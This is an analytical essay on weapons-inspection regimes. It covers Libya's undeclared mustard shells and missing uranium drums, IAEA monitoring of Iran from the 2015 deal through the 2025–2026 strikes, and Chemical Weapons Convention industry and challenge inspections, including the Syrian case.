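OPCW inspectors had been visiting Libya regularly since 2004, but their routine inspections covered only declared sites. To have them look elsewhere, another member state would have had to request a challenge inspection, and no state had ever requested one. The American and British teams could ask to see any place they suspected, but they needed leads to know where to look. Spies inside Khan's network had given them many leads on the nuclear program. The teams apparently had none on the hidden shells, so Libya could grant every request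 for access and still conceal them.

The new government invited the inspectors back. In November 2011 they visited the Ruwagha depot, in the south-eastern desert, and confirmed that nobody had taken any of the declared stock during the war. They returned in January 2012 to examine the undeclared weapons, which were by then in the same depot, according to the OPCW (2012).

Accounts differ on whether the shells contained chemical agent. An OPCW spokesman said in January 2012 that they were "not loaded with agents", according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. Two years later, the OPCW described the newly declared mustard agent as inside artillery shells and bombs, according to Horner's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. The later description is probably more reliable because workers had destroyed the weapons by then.

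The discovery raised Libya's total to 26.3 tonnes of mustard agent, of which Gaddafi had hidden about 6 percent. The hidden part mattered more than its weight suggests, because bulk agent is of little use in battle without shells or bombs to deliver it, and Gaddafi had kept several hundred munitions while letting foreigners watch the destruction of his other, empty bombs.

Canada paid for repairs at the destruction site, and Germany and the United States supplied equipment. Workers finished destroying the bulk agent in May 2013 and the shells and bombs on 26 January 2014. About 850 tonnes of less dangerous chemicals still had to be destroyed.

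### Ten drums of uranium

Libya had also imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, and most of it was still in the country when civil war broke out. It was natural uranium, far from usable in a bomb, and the IAEA had verified the amount.

In March 2023 inspectors reached a storage site that the government did not control, after postponing a visit the year before because of poor security in the region. They found that ten drums, holding about 2.5 tonnes of uranium, were missing. The missing material could have yielded about 14 kg of weapons-grade uranium, based on the Associated Press (2023) figure of 5.6 kg per tonne, but only for someone with conversion and enrichment plants.

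Two days later, forces loyal to the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar said they had found the drums about 5 km away. Their spokesman suggested that fighters from Chad had mistaken the drums for weapons, according to TRT World's *Haftar's militia claims it found uranium reported missing by IAEA in Libya*. His statement mentioned 10 drums, but his video showed 18. Reuters reported that IAEA inspectors returned the following week and found only "a relatively small amount" still missing.

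Verification worked here, since inspectors noticed that about 0.1 percent of the material Libya had imported was missing. But they could not guard the site or visit it when they had planned to.

### Busch and Pilat's verdict

In their book, Busch and Pilat see "very real successes" in the Libyan case, above all the verified destruction of the nuclear programme. They add that some suspicions remained at the time, and that the 2011 discovery justified them "at least to a degree".

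Their judgement of the nuclear side has held up well. Gaddafi's enemies took over his depots and laboratories in 2011 and reported the hidden shells within months. They had every reason to report a hidden nuclear plant too, but none has come to light. The 2023 episode was a failure to guard declared uranium, not evidence of a false declaration.

"At least to a degree" understates the chemical side, where Libya's false declaration lasted more than seven years while inspectors were regularly in the country. Busch and Pilat want states to use challenge inspections more, but these would have helped in Libya only if some government had known which site to name.

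### What Gaddafi got for disarming

Bush offered Libya a return to "the family of nations" if it declared its weapons in full and let others verify their destruction. He promised no other concessions and no security guarantee. In February 2004 Bolton said the timing of sanctions relief would depend on how fast Libya dismantled its programmes, according to Reuters' *GERMANY* (2004). By July the United States had eased sanctions and taken steps towards restoring diplomatic relations, and Bolton said Washington "has kept its word to Libya", VOA reported. Full diplomatic relations followed in 2006.

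American officials also promoted the deal to other countries. In Seoul in July 2004, Bolton urged North Korea to follow the "Libyan model", which The Washington Times (2004) described as giving up nuclear arms while keeping its leadership.

Gaddafi's government lasted seven more years. In March 2011, with his forces closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised a no-fly zone and the use of force to protect civilians. According to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, NATO's air campaign helped the rebels, who took Tripoli in August. In October they captured and killed Gaddafi.

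Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for having shipped his nuclear equipment to the West. When Bolton, by then President Trump's national security adviser, proposed the Libyan model for North Korea again in 2018, Pyongyang took it as a threat.

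North Korea's argument is that NATO would not have dared to bomb a country with nuclear weapons, whatever its reasons. Defenders of the deal reply that the intervention had nothing to do with weapons. It followed an uprising that no foreign government had planned, the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, and Western leaders feared a massacre in Benghazi. All of this is true, but it does not answer North Korea's argument, because a government thinking of disarming cannot know what quarrels it will have in eight years or who will be in office in Washington. Keeping inspectors' findings confidential would not remove this danger, which comes from giving up the weapon.

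Gaddafi had no bomb to give up and little prospect of one. After two decades his engineers had not completed a single centrifuge cascade, and Western spies were watching his main supplier. He still had mustard agent in 2011, some of it in hidden shells, and it did not deter NATO. Libya is therefore weak evidence that disarming led to Gaddafi's death. Its example is a stronger warning to a government that already has nuclear weapons, as North Korea did by 2011, because that government would be giving up the kind of weapon that might well have kept NATO out of Libya.

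## Iran: from intrusive monitoring to none

A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuges to Iran years before it sold them to Libya, and Iran made much more progress with them. From 2016, Iran accepted closer monitoring than any other country has agreed to in peacetime. Since June 2025 it has kept inspectors out of its enrichment plants, and the IAEA does not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is.

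### Natanz and the first referral

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. When inspectors reached Natanz the following February, they found a pilot enrichment plant and underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. The plant at Arak was to make heavy water for a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium.

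Iran argued that it had broken no rule by building in secret. The original version of Code 3.1 required a state to send the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency had since adopted a modified version, which requires the design as soon as the state decides to build, but Iran had not yet accepted it. Iran had broken its safeguards agreement in other ways, however, by importing uranium without reporting it and by testing centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran.

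The Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, as MyJoyOnline recounts. Russia and China voted for the referral. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, and then stopped. By 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, several of which imposed sanctions, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, a few days before American, British and French leaders revealed it. By then Iran had gone back to the 180-day rule.

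American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran had a coordinated weapons programme until 2003 and carried out isolated experiments for some years afterwards. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb.

### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in July 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride gas, and run 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear sanctions.

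To break the deal at Natanz, Iran would have had to enrich above the limit in front of the inspectors. Previously, inspectors had taken samples of the gas and waited weeks for a laboratory to analyse them. The deal added online enrichment monitors, which measure the gas as it flows through a pipe. A detector counts gamma rays at the energy that uranium-235 emits, which shows how much of that isotope is in the pipe, and pressure and temperature sensors show how much gas there is altogether:

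enrichment = uranium-235 in the pipe ÷ all uranium in the pipe

Suppose gas enriched to 3.5 percent gives 1,000 counts a minute (an invented figure). If the operator doubles the pressure, the count rises to 2,000, but the pressure reading explains the rise. If the count doubles at a steady pressure, enrichment has doubled to 7 percent. Uranium that sticks to the pipe adds to the count, so the instrument has to correct for it.

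A monitor at Natanz could not detect enrichment at a secret plant, but such a plant would need centrifuges and uranium, and the deal let inspectors track centrifuges from the factory and uranium from the mine. The hardest parts of a centrifuge to make are the rotor tube, a thin cylinder that spins at very high speed, and the bellows that join its sections. Iran declared its stock of both, and the IAEA put cameras on the machines that made them. If a workshop made 1,000 tubes and inspectors found 940 in centrifuges or storage and 60 broken, none were left for a secret plant.

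| Measure | What it was meant to catch | Agreed duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals | Enrichment above the limit, or removal of material, at declared plants | 15 years |
| Daily access to Natanz on request | The same | 15 years |
| Surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows | Centrifuges for a secret plant | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Uranium for a secret plant | 25 years |
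| A deadline for access to disputed sites | Delay at undeclared sites | 15 years |
| Additional Protocol | Undeclared activity of any kind | Provisional, with Iran to seek ratification within eight years |

If Iran had a 50% chance of hiding a uranium supply, a centrifuge workshop and an enrichment plant each, it would have had a one in eight chance of hiding all three. This assumes the three chances are independent and that Iran could not again buy uranium or centrifuges abroad. The IAEA (2025) estimated that it spent €10.4 million a year on this monitoring, including the Additional Protocol.

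### Twenty-four days for a disputed site

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to undeclared places but sets no deadline for resolving disputes over that access. The 2015 nuclear deal set one. If Iran's answers about a site didn't satisfy the IAEA, the agency could ask for access and give its reasons in writing. Iran then had 14 days to admit the inspectors or agree on another way to settle the question. If that failed, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it.

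The commission had eight members: Iran, the six other governments and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could overrule Iran, Russia and China together. If Iran still refused, any other party could take the matter to the Security Council after a dispute procedure. The old UN sanctions would then return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions. This mechanism, known as snapback, was designed to avoid the deadlock that had protected North Korea.

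Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, compared the procedure to giving a drug dealer 24 days' notice of a search. The comparison is fair for work such as calculating a bomb's behaviour or testing explosives, because a team could pack up and leave little behind. Uranium is harder to remove. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric for months and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium there. At Rashdiya, however, Iraq had dug away the topsoil and left nothing detectable. The procedure would probably have caught most enrichment work, but it would have been a poor check on weapon design. The IAEA is not publicly known to have used it.

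### The other objections, and the compliance record

Critics also objected that the main limits would expire. From about 2031 Iran could have enriched uranium to any level in any quantity, and the special surveillance would have ended by 2041. Supporters replied that the ordinary safeguards agreement and, if Iran ratified it, the Additional Protocol would remain. That was true, but those agreements only let inspectors monitor a large enrichment programme and don't prohibit one.

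The deal's treatment of the past was also weak. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003. The Board then closed the file, although Iran had left some questions unanswered. In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on that work from a Tehran warehouse. Inspectors followed up leads and found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Iran's failure to explain the traces was the basis for the finding against it in 2025.

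Quarter after quarter, the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. The Trump administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017. These findings covered what inspectors could measure. The agency had not reached the broader conclusion that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

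### How the monitoring came apart

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected to its expiry dates and to the fact that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in steps, hoping to make the Europeans compensate it for the lost trade. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in February 2026 that the withdrawal "dealt a profound blow to trust", as quoted in The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026).

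In February 2021, after the assassination of its leading nuclear weapons scientist, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring. It agreed to leave the cameras running but kept the recordings, which it would hand over only if sanctions ended. The sanctions did not end, and the IAEA never got the recordings.

That June, saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, destroying one IAEA camera and damaging another. Iran removed the rest. Iranian officials suggested that the attackers had used the cameras. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, rejected this and showed reporters a camera of the same type, which stores its pictures and does not transmit them. Crisis Group records that in September 2021 he told the Board that Iran's refusal to allow access to the equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's continuity of knowledge.

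In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran over the undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor at Natanz. Ordinary safeguards continued and were still useful. In January 2023 inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow found that Iran had reconnected two cascades without telling them, and samples contained particles enriched to almost 84 percent. Iran called the enrichment level an accidental fluctuation.

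Until June 2025, inspectors could still measure how much uranium Iran had enriched at its declared plants, but they had already lost the ability to count its centrifuges. The IAEA says it has had no access to the workshops since February 2021, so it can give no information on how many centrifuges Iran now has.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

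The agency judges that the attacks affected seven facilities that had held declared nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Another 13 declared facilities were undamaged. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency and giving the Supreme National Security Council control over access, according to Iran International.

In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and Araghchi agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile started the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions, which returned on 28 September. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. It still let inspectors into undamaged sites about a dozen times that autumn, but not into Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, according to The Jerusalem Post.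 On 20 November the Board asked for detailed reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

The bombing seriously damaged Iran's plants, but it also ended inspectors' measurements of what was in them. Until days before the attack, inspectors had been measuring a large stock of material close to weapons grade. The 1998 bombing of Iraq had a similar effect, with inspectors staying away for almost four years.

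### The missing 440.9 kg

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. It had verified 432.9 kg directly and worked out the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. The uncertainty was therefore small compared with the amount needed for one bomb, and a visit within a few weeks would have resolved most of it.

At 60 percent enrichment, one significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) takes about 42 kg of uranium:

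25 ÷ 0.60 = 41.7 kg, and 440.9 ÷ 41.7 = 10.6

Iran had about ten significant quantities of uranium. This was raw material, which Iran would normally be expected to enrich to about 90 percent before making weapons.

That last step, from 60 to 90 percent, takes little further enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. An operator has to remove roughly 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 percent, and only about four more to reach 90 percent. Based on rough public estimates of the performance of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, one cascade of about 170 could produce enough for a bomb from 50 kg of this stock in about a month. That many centrifuges would fit in an ordinary workshop, which is why the unknown number made since 2021 matters so much.

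The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge over this uranium because it cannot reach its seals and cameras to check whether its earlier measurements still hold. It aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but has gone almost eighteen months without checking Iran's. The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for one day in 2025, and the agency cannot confirm that the uranium still exists or where it is.

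Some of Iran's enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly at the tunnel entrance, and asked to inspect. The pictures didn't show what was in the vehicles. Grossi had said in October 2025 that movement near the stock did not imply that Iran was enriching again.

Even a fully cooperative Iran might not be able to account for all its uranium now. If inspectors returned, dug out the cylinders and measured 380 kg, Iran might say that the other 61 kg, nearly one and a half significant quantities, had leaked out under a collapsed roof. This would be plausible because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moist air, and samples from the rubble could confirm a leak. But the samples would be much less useful for showing whether 61 kg had escaped or 15. Inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq, which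 said it had secretly blown up its own bombs, whereas Iran's sites were bombed by other countries.

### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

Grossi attended indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. A ceasefire followed in April. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, Iran's only working power reactor, between 1 and 3 June.

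In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks. American officials read a draft to journalists, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The draft called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and waived American sanctions without permanently ending them. Diluting the stock enriched to 60 percent to the old limit of 3.67 percent would take more than eight tonnes of natural uranium.

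The parties disagreed within days about whether the memorandum gave inspectors access. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said there were no plans to open the bombed sites or the nuclear material to inspectors. He said access would have to wait for a final agreement and "practical steps" to lift sanctions, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said complying with the memorandum required inspections. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that he first wanted to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

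Grossi had the better argument about the end of the process, because nobody could confirm without measuring the stock that Iran had diluted it, but that doesn't settle when inspectors should arrive. Gharibabadi was withholding access until Iran received sanctions relief, as Iraq had wanted to do in the 1990s. The memorandum failed before anyone had to resolve the question of timing. Iran says the United States violated it after three weeks and resumed its attacks. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to conflicting positions on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

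### The second referral

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. After the June 2025 finding of non-compliance, the Board put this off at successive meetings to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against.

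In 2006 a referral led to sanctions within the year, with Russian and Chinese support. This time both countries can be expected to veto any new sanctions, so the referral looks largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia and China also reject the 2025 snapback, which formally bypassed their veto but could not make them enforce sanctions they regard as void. On 2 December 2026 Iran wrote to the UN that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had permanently expired in October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

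Inspectors visited Bushehr once more in September. In November Grossi suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Arab News. He also reported that the agency still did not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant at Isfahan in June 2025. The agency had planned a visit that month but cancelled it when the bombing began. Under the modified Code 3.1, Iran would have had to supply the plant's design when it decided to build it.

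At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the bombed sites while it refused to condemn the strikes.

### Would inspections guide the next attack?

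Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the November meeting that Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while providing detailed information about its sites. According to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, he blamed the attacks for the loss of continuity of knowledge. Iran says inspectors' findings would help the United States and Israel choose their next targets.

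They could do so without a leak. IAEA reports on Iran go to the Board, on which the United States has a seat, and to the Security Council. In November 2025 the Board asked for these reports to include the locations, quantities and chemical forms of Iran's enriched uranium. The June 2026 report, which the Board made public within a week, names the Isfahan tunnels as a place where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Confidential reports also reach the press quickly. AFP saw the November report on the day the agency circulated it.

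Iranian officials accuse Grossi personally of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. No public evidence confirms this. Grossi denies that the agency aided the attacks, and told reporters that no one could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action (The National, 2025). The first strikes came one day after the Board's finding, but an air campaign on the scale of June 2025 takes far longer than that to prepare. Natanz and Fordow had also been publicly known for years. Iran can cite the American use of UNSCOM to spy on Iraq as a precedent, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the same thing happened here.

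An attacker would learn more from new inspections than from the old ones. They would reveal where the newest enrichment plant and the surviving uranium are, which is what a planner in Washington or Jerusalem would most like to know. On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The risk to Iran is an unusually clear case of the security half of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the monitor has already attacked twice.

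The Jewish Press replies that transparency is the surest protection against attack. Inspectors were still visiting Natanz and Fordow when Israel began bombing in June 2025, which counts against this claim. But the bombing is not a clean test, because Iran had by then been cutting back on monitoring for more than four years and had enriched uranium far beyond any evident civilian need. Iran was never attacked in this way while the 2015 deal was working.

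The four Western governments base their case on law. Speaking for them, Farrey (2026) told the Board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that no war or threat can suspend the safeguards agreement. Farrey added that the IAEA sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep its inspectors out of the damaged plants, and that they could start at short notice. Even if the buildings are safe to enter, however, inspectors cannot rule out another air raid.

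Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, answers that treaty law excuses a state when events make performance impossible or radically change the circumstances. He points out that the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. He also argues that the Board cannot find non-compliance when the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

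The last point is weak, because Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. Iran's claim that compliance is impossible is more convincing for access to a collapsed hall under threat of bombing than for a written report on what the hall contained, which Iran has also withheld. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the new plant's design at an office in Tehran instead of at the site, but Iran did not accept. Iran's other conditions also undermine the claim, because neither condemning the strikes nor lifting sanctions would make any site safer to enter.

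Iran's decisions about which sites to open to inspectors don't show whether it fears an attack or the discovery of diverted uranium. Inspectors at Bushehr, a large, well-known power station, would learn little that an attacker could use, but the missing uranium is nowhere near it. At the bombed sites, the same facts would help an attacker and expose a diversion. The undamaged laboratories are a better test. Foreign governments have known for decades where the Tehran Research Reactor is, and Iran let inspectors into many undamaged sites in late 2025, under much the same threat. During 2026 it has closed all of them except Bushehr. That looks more like bargaining than protection, although Iran was at war for part of the year and has been expecting more strikes since.

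## Chemical weapons: routine inspection of industry and the Syrian case

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so inspectors who find it in an undeclared building know that something is wrong. Chemical weapons inspectors usually have a harder time because the chemicals they look for can also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks, is one reaction away from mustard agent, and phosphorus trichloride is a starting material for both pesticides and nerve agents. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors therefore have to visit ordinary factories.

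The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a weapon when put in a bomb. Inspectors cannot measure purpose, so the negotiators also drew up three lists, called *schedules*, based on how dangerous a chemical is and how much civilian industry needs it. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, VX and mustard, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals are made in bulk. Chlorine is on none of the lists because it is so common.

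### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia had roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States 28,000. OPCW inspectors were on site around the clock while the large destruction plants were running. They counted the shells and containers going in, and sampled some of the contents to check that the host wasn't burning something harmless and keeping the agent. They then followed each batch through the plant using cameras and gauges.

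The treaty's deadline for destroying stockpiles was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States, slowed partly by local opposition to incinerators, destroyed its last weapon, a sarin rocket, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. In November 2026 Britain credited the Convention with helping to rid the world of "entire declared stockpiles" in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The word "declared" matters because Libya and Syria both kept weapons they had not declared.

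### How the OPCW chooses plants

Members declare their relevant chemical plants every year. Above a certain output, a plant becomes liable to routine inspection.

| What the plant handles | Examples | Threshold, tonnes a year | Notice | Longest visit, unless both sides agree to more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | Thiodiglycol, some flame retardants | 10 for most | 48 hours | 96 hours |
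| Schedule 3 chemicals | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 200 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals made by synthesis | Many pesticides and solvents | 200 | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The last row covers thousands of factories that may never have handled a scheduled chemical. Some make small batches of many products in corrosion-resistant vessels, and could switch to making a nerve agent more easily than a huge plant built for one product.

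The agency chooses Schedule 2 plants largely by risk. It picks the others partly at random, using weights that spread the visits across countries. The treaty limits yearly visits to these other plants in any one country to three plus 5 percent of the number declared, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such plants can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year. For a country with 1,000, the formula gives 53, but the limit is 20, so inspectors can visit at most 2 percent of those plants in a year.

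Before the pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industry inspections a year, about 170 of them at plants in the last row of the table. There were more than 4,000 such plants, so each could expect an inspection about once every 25 years. On a visit, inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. These inspections might deter a company from secretly making a weapon, but they would do little to stop a government from making nerve agent in an undeclared military laboratory, as Syria did.

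### What the chemical companies wanted

Companies worried that inspectors would learn trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a reactor's temperature, its catalyst or a customer list. Even so, the American, European and Japanese industry associations advised the negotiators for much of the 1980s and publicly supported a ban. They did not want people to associate their members with poison gas, particularly after Western firms had helped Iraq and Libya to make it. They also expected export controls to tighten if there was no treaty.

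In the late 1980s, governments tested draft inspection procedures at working factories with the owners' help. In 1989, officials from more than 60 countries met industry representatives in Canberra to discuss the treaty. The final treaty has an annex on confidentiality and limits most factory visits to a day. It also allows managed access, which lets a plant manager log off computers or keep inspectors away from an unrelated production line.

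Inspectors can analyse samples on site with an instrument that separates a sample into its compounds and breaks up their molecules, which leaves a pattern of fragments characteristic of each compound. Software compares these patterns with a library. The company can ask for a "blinded" mode, which works much like the information barriers designed for warheads and shows inspectors only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty. However, a new agent missing from the library would not show up. The treaty's members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in England.

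American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Their trade association estimated that they could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade with non-members. (American drug companies later opposed similar inspections for biological weapons.) Congress still limited the inspections in a 1998 law, which forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. Other governments can cite this law if they want to do the same.

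### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

The treaty provides for challenge inspections of plants that a state has not declared. Any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse.

| Time | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The Director-General notifies the host |
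| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The host takes the team to the edge of the site, or to a wider perimeter if they disagree about the boundary |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The host gives the team access inside |
| The next 84 hours | The team inspects, under managed access |

To stop an inspection, 31 of the Council's 41 members must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. The inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it, so the accuser doesn't need the support of a majority.

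The host can have five days between receiving notice and letting inspectors inside. That is much shorter than the 24 days in the 2015 Iran deal, and the team can check departing vehicles while it waits. But the host could still move a few shells or burn documents before the team reaches the gate.

This makes a request risky for the accuser. Suppose, for illustration, that a government is 80 percent sure a site holds banned weapons and thinks inspectors would have an even chance of finding proof if it does. By that estimate, there is a 60 percent chance that inspectors will find nothing, which the accused would present as an acquittal. The accuser must also disclose some of what it knows, which could expose a spy. According to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the request has to name the country and describe the site and the suspected violation. The accused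 may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's own military sites.

In the Convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. At the November 2026 conference, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty, citing Novichok poisonings and the use of riot-control agents in Ukraine. Britain wants the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine, but no government has requested a challenge inspection in Russia. Governments have less dramatic ways to raise suspicions, such as private consultations. Long disuse has also made a request more provocative, because the first one would look like an extraordinary accusation. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent, partly for this reason.

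*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers Syria as the first case for such an inspection. A request would have tested the procedure, but the inspection might not have found much. A special decision in 2013 already allowed the OPCW to inspect any site in Syria that another member linked to the chemical weapons programme. The inspectors' main difficulties were the war and a government that lied to them.

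### Syria joins under threat of air strikes

On 21 August 2013 sarin rockets hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. UN investigators were already in the city because Syria had asked for an inquiry into an earlier attack. They confirmed the use of sarin. President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September.

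Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. States normally destroy such stocks at home, but nobody could build a destruction plant in Syria during the civil war. Syrian forces drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, partly through contested areas, and Danish and Norwegian ships took them away. Inspectors could not safely reach every site, so at one near Aleppo, Syrian staff filmed for them with a sealed camera that recorded its location. The last shipment left on 23 June 2014, more than four months late. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and other countries destroyed most of the rest on land.

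By then inspectors had begun to doubt the declaration. Syria soon added a facility it had left out, for producing ricin, a plant poison. Samples from a military research centre contained traces of nerve agent chemicals that Syria could not explain. Over the following years it amended its declaration more than a dozen times. Reuters reported in 2017 that at least 2,000 bomb casings designed for chemicals were unaccounted for. Syria said it had converted them into conventional bombs.

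### Attacks during disarmament

Chlorine attacks on rebel-held towns began in April 2014, while trucks were still carrying the declared chemicals to Latakia. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which could say whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to name the perpetrators. It attributed three chlorine attacks to the Syrian government and two mustard attacks to Islamic State.

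It also investigated a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017. In 2014 inspectors had sampled Syria's main sarin ingredient before it was destroyed. The investigators compared the impurities in these samples with those in sarin from the town, and concluded that the attackers had most likely used an ingredient from Syria's own stockpile. That would mean Syria had kept some of it back, unless somebody had stolen it. The investigators blamed the government, based on this finding and on evidence about the aircraft and the bomb crater.

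Russia rejected the finding and objected that investigators had not taken samples at Shayrat, the air base that the United States said the attack came from. Earlier that year, The Century Foundation reported that OPCW officials considered Shayrat irrelevant to the fact-finding mission because that mission could not name perpetrators. That reason did not apply to the joint investigation, which visited the base in October 2017 but took no samples. Russia's complaint about method was reasonable, but samples from the base could not have explained away the chemical match. In October and November 2017, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, which then closed.

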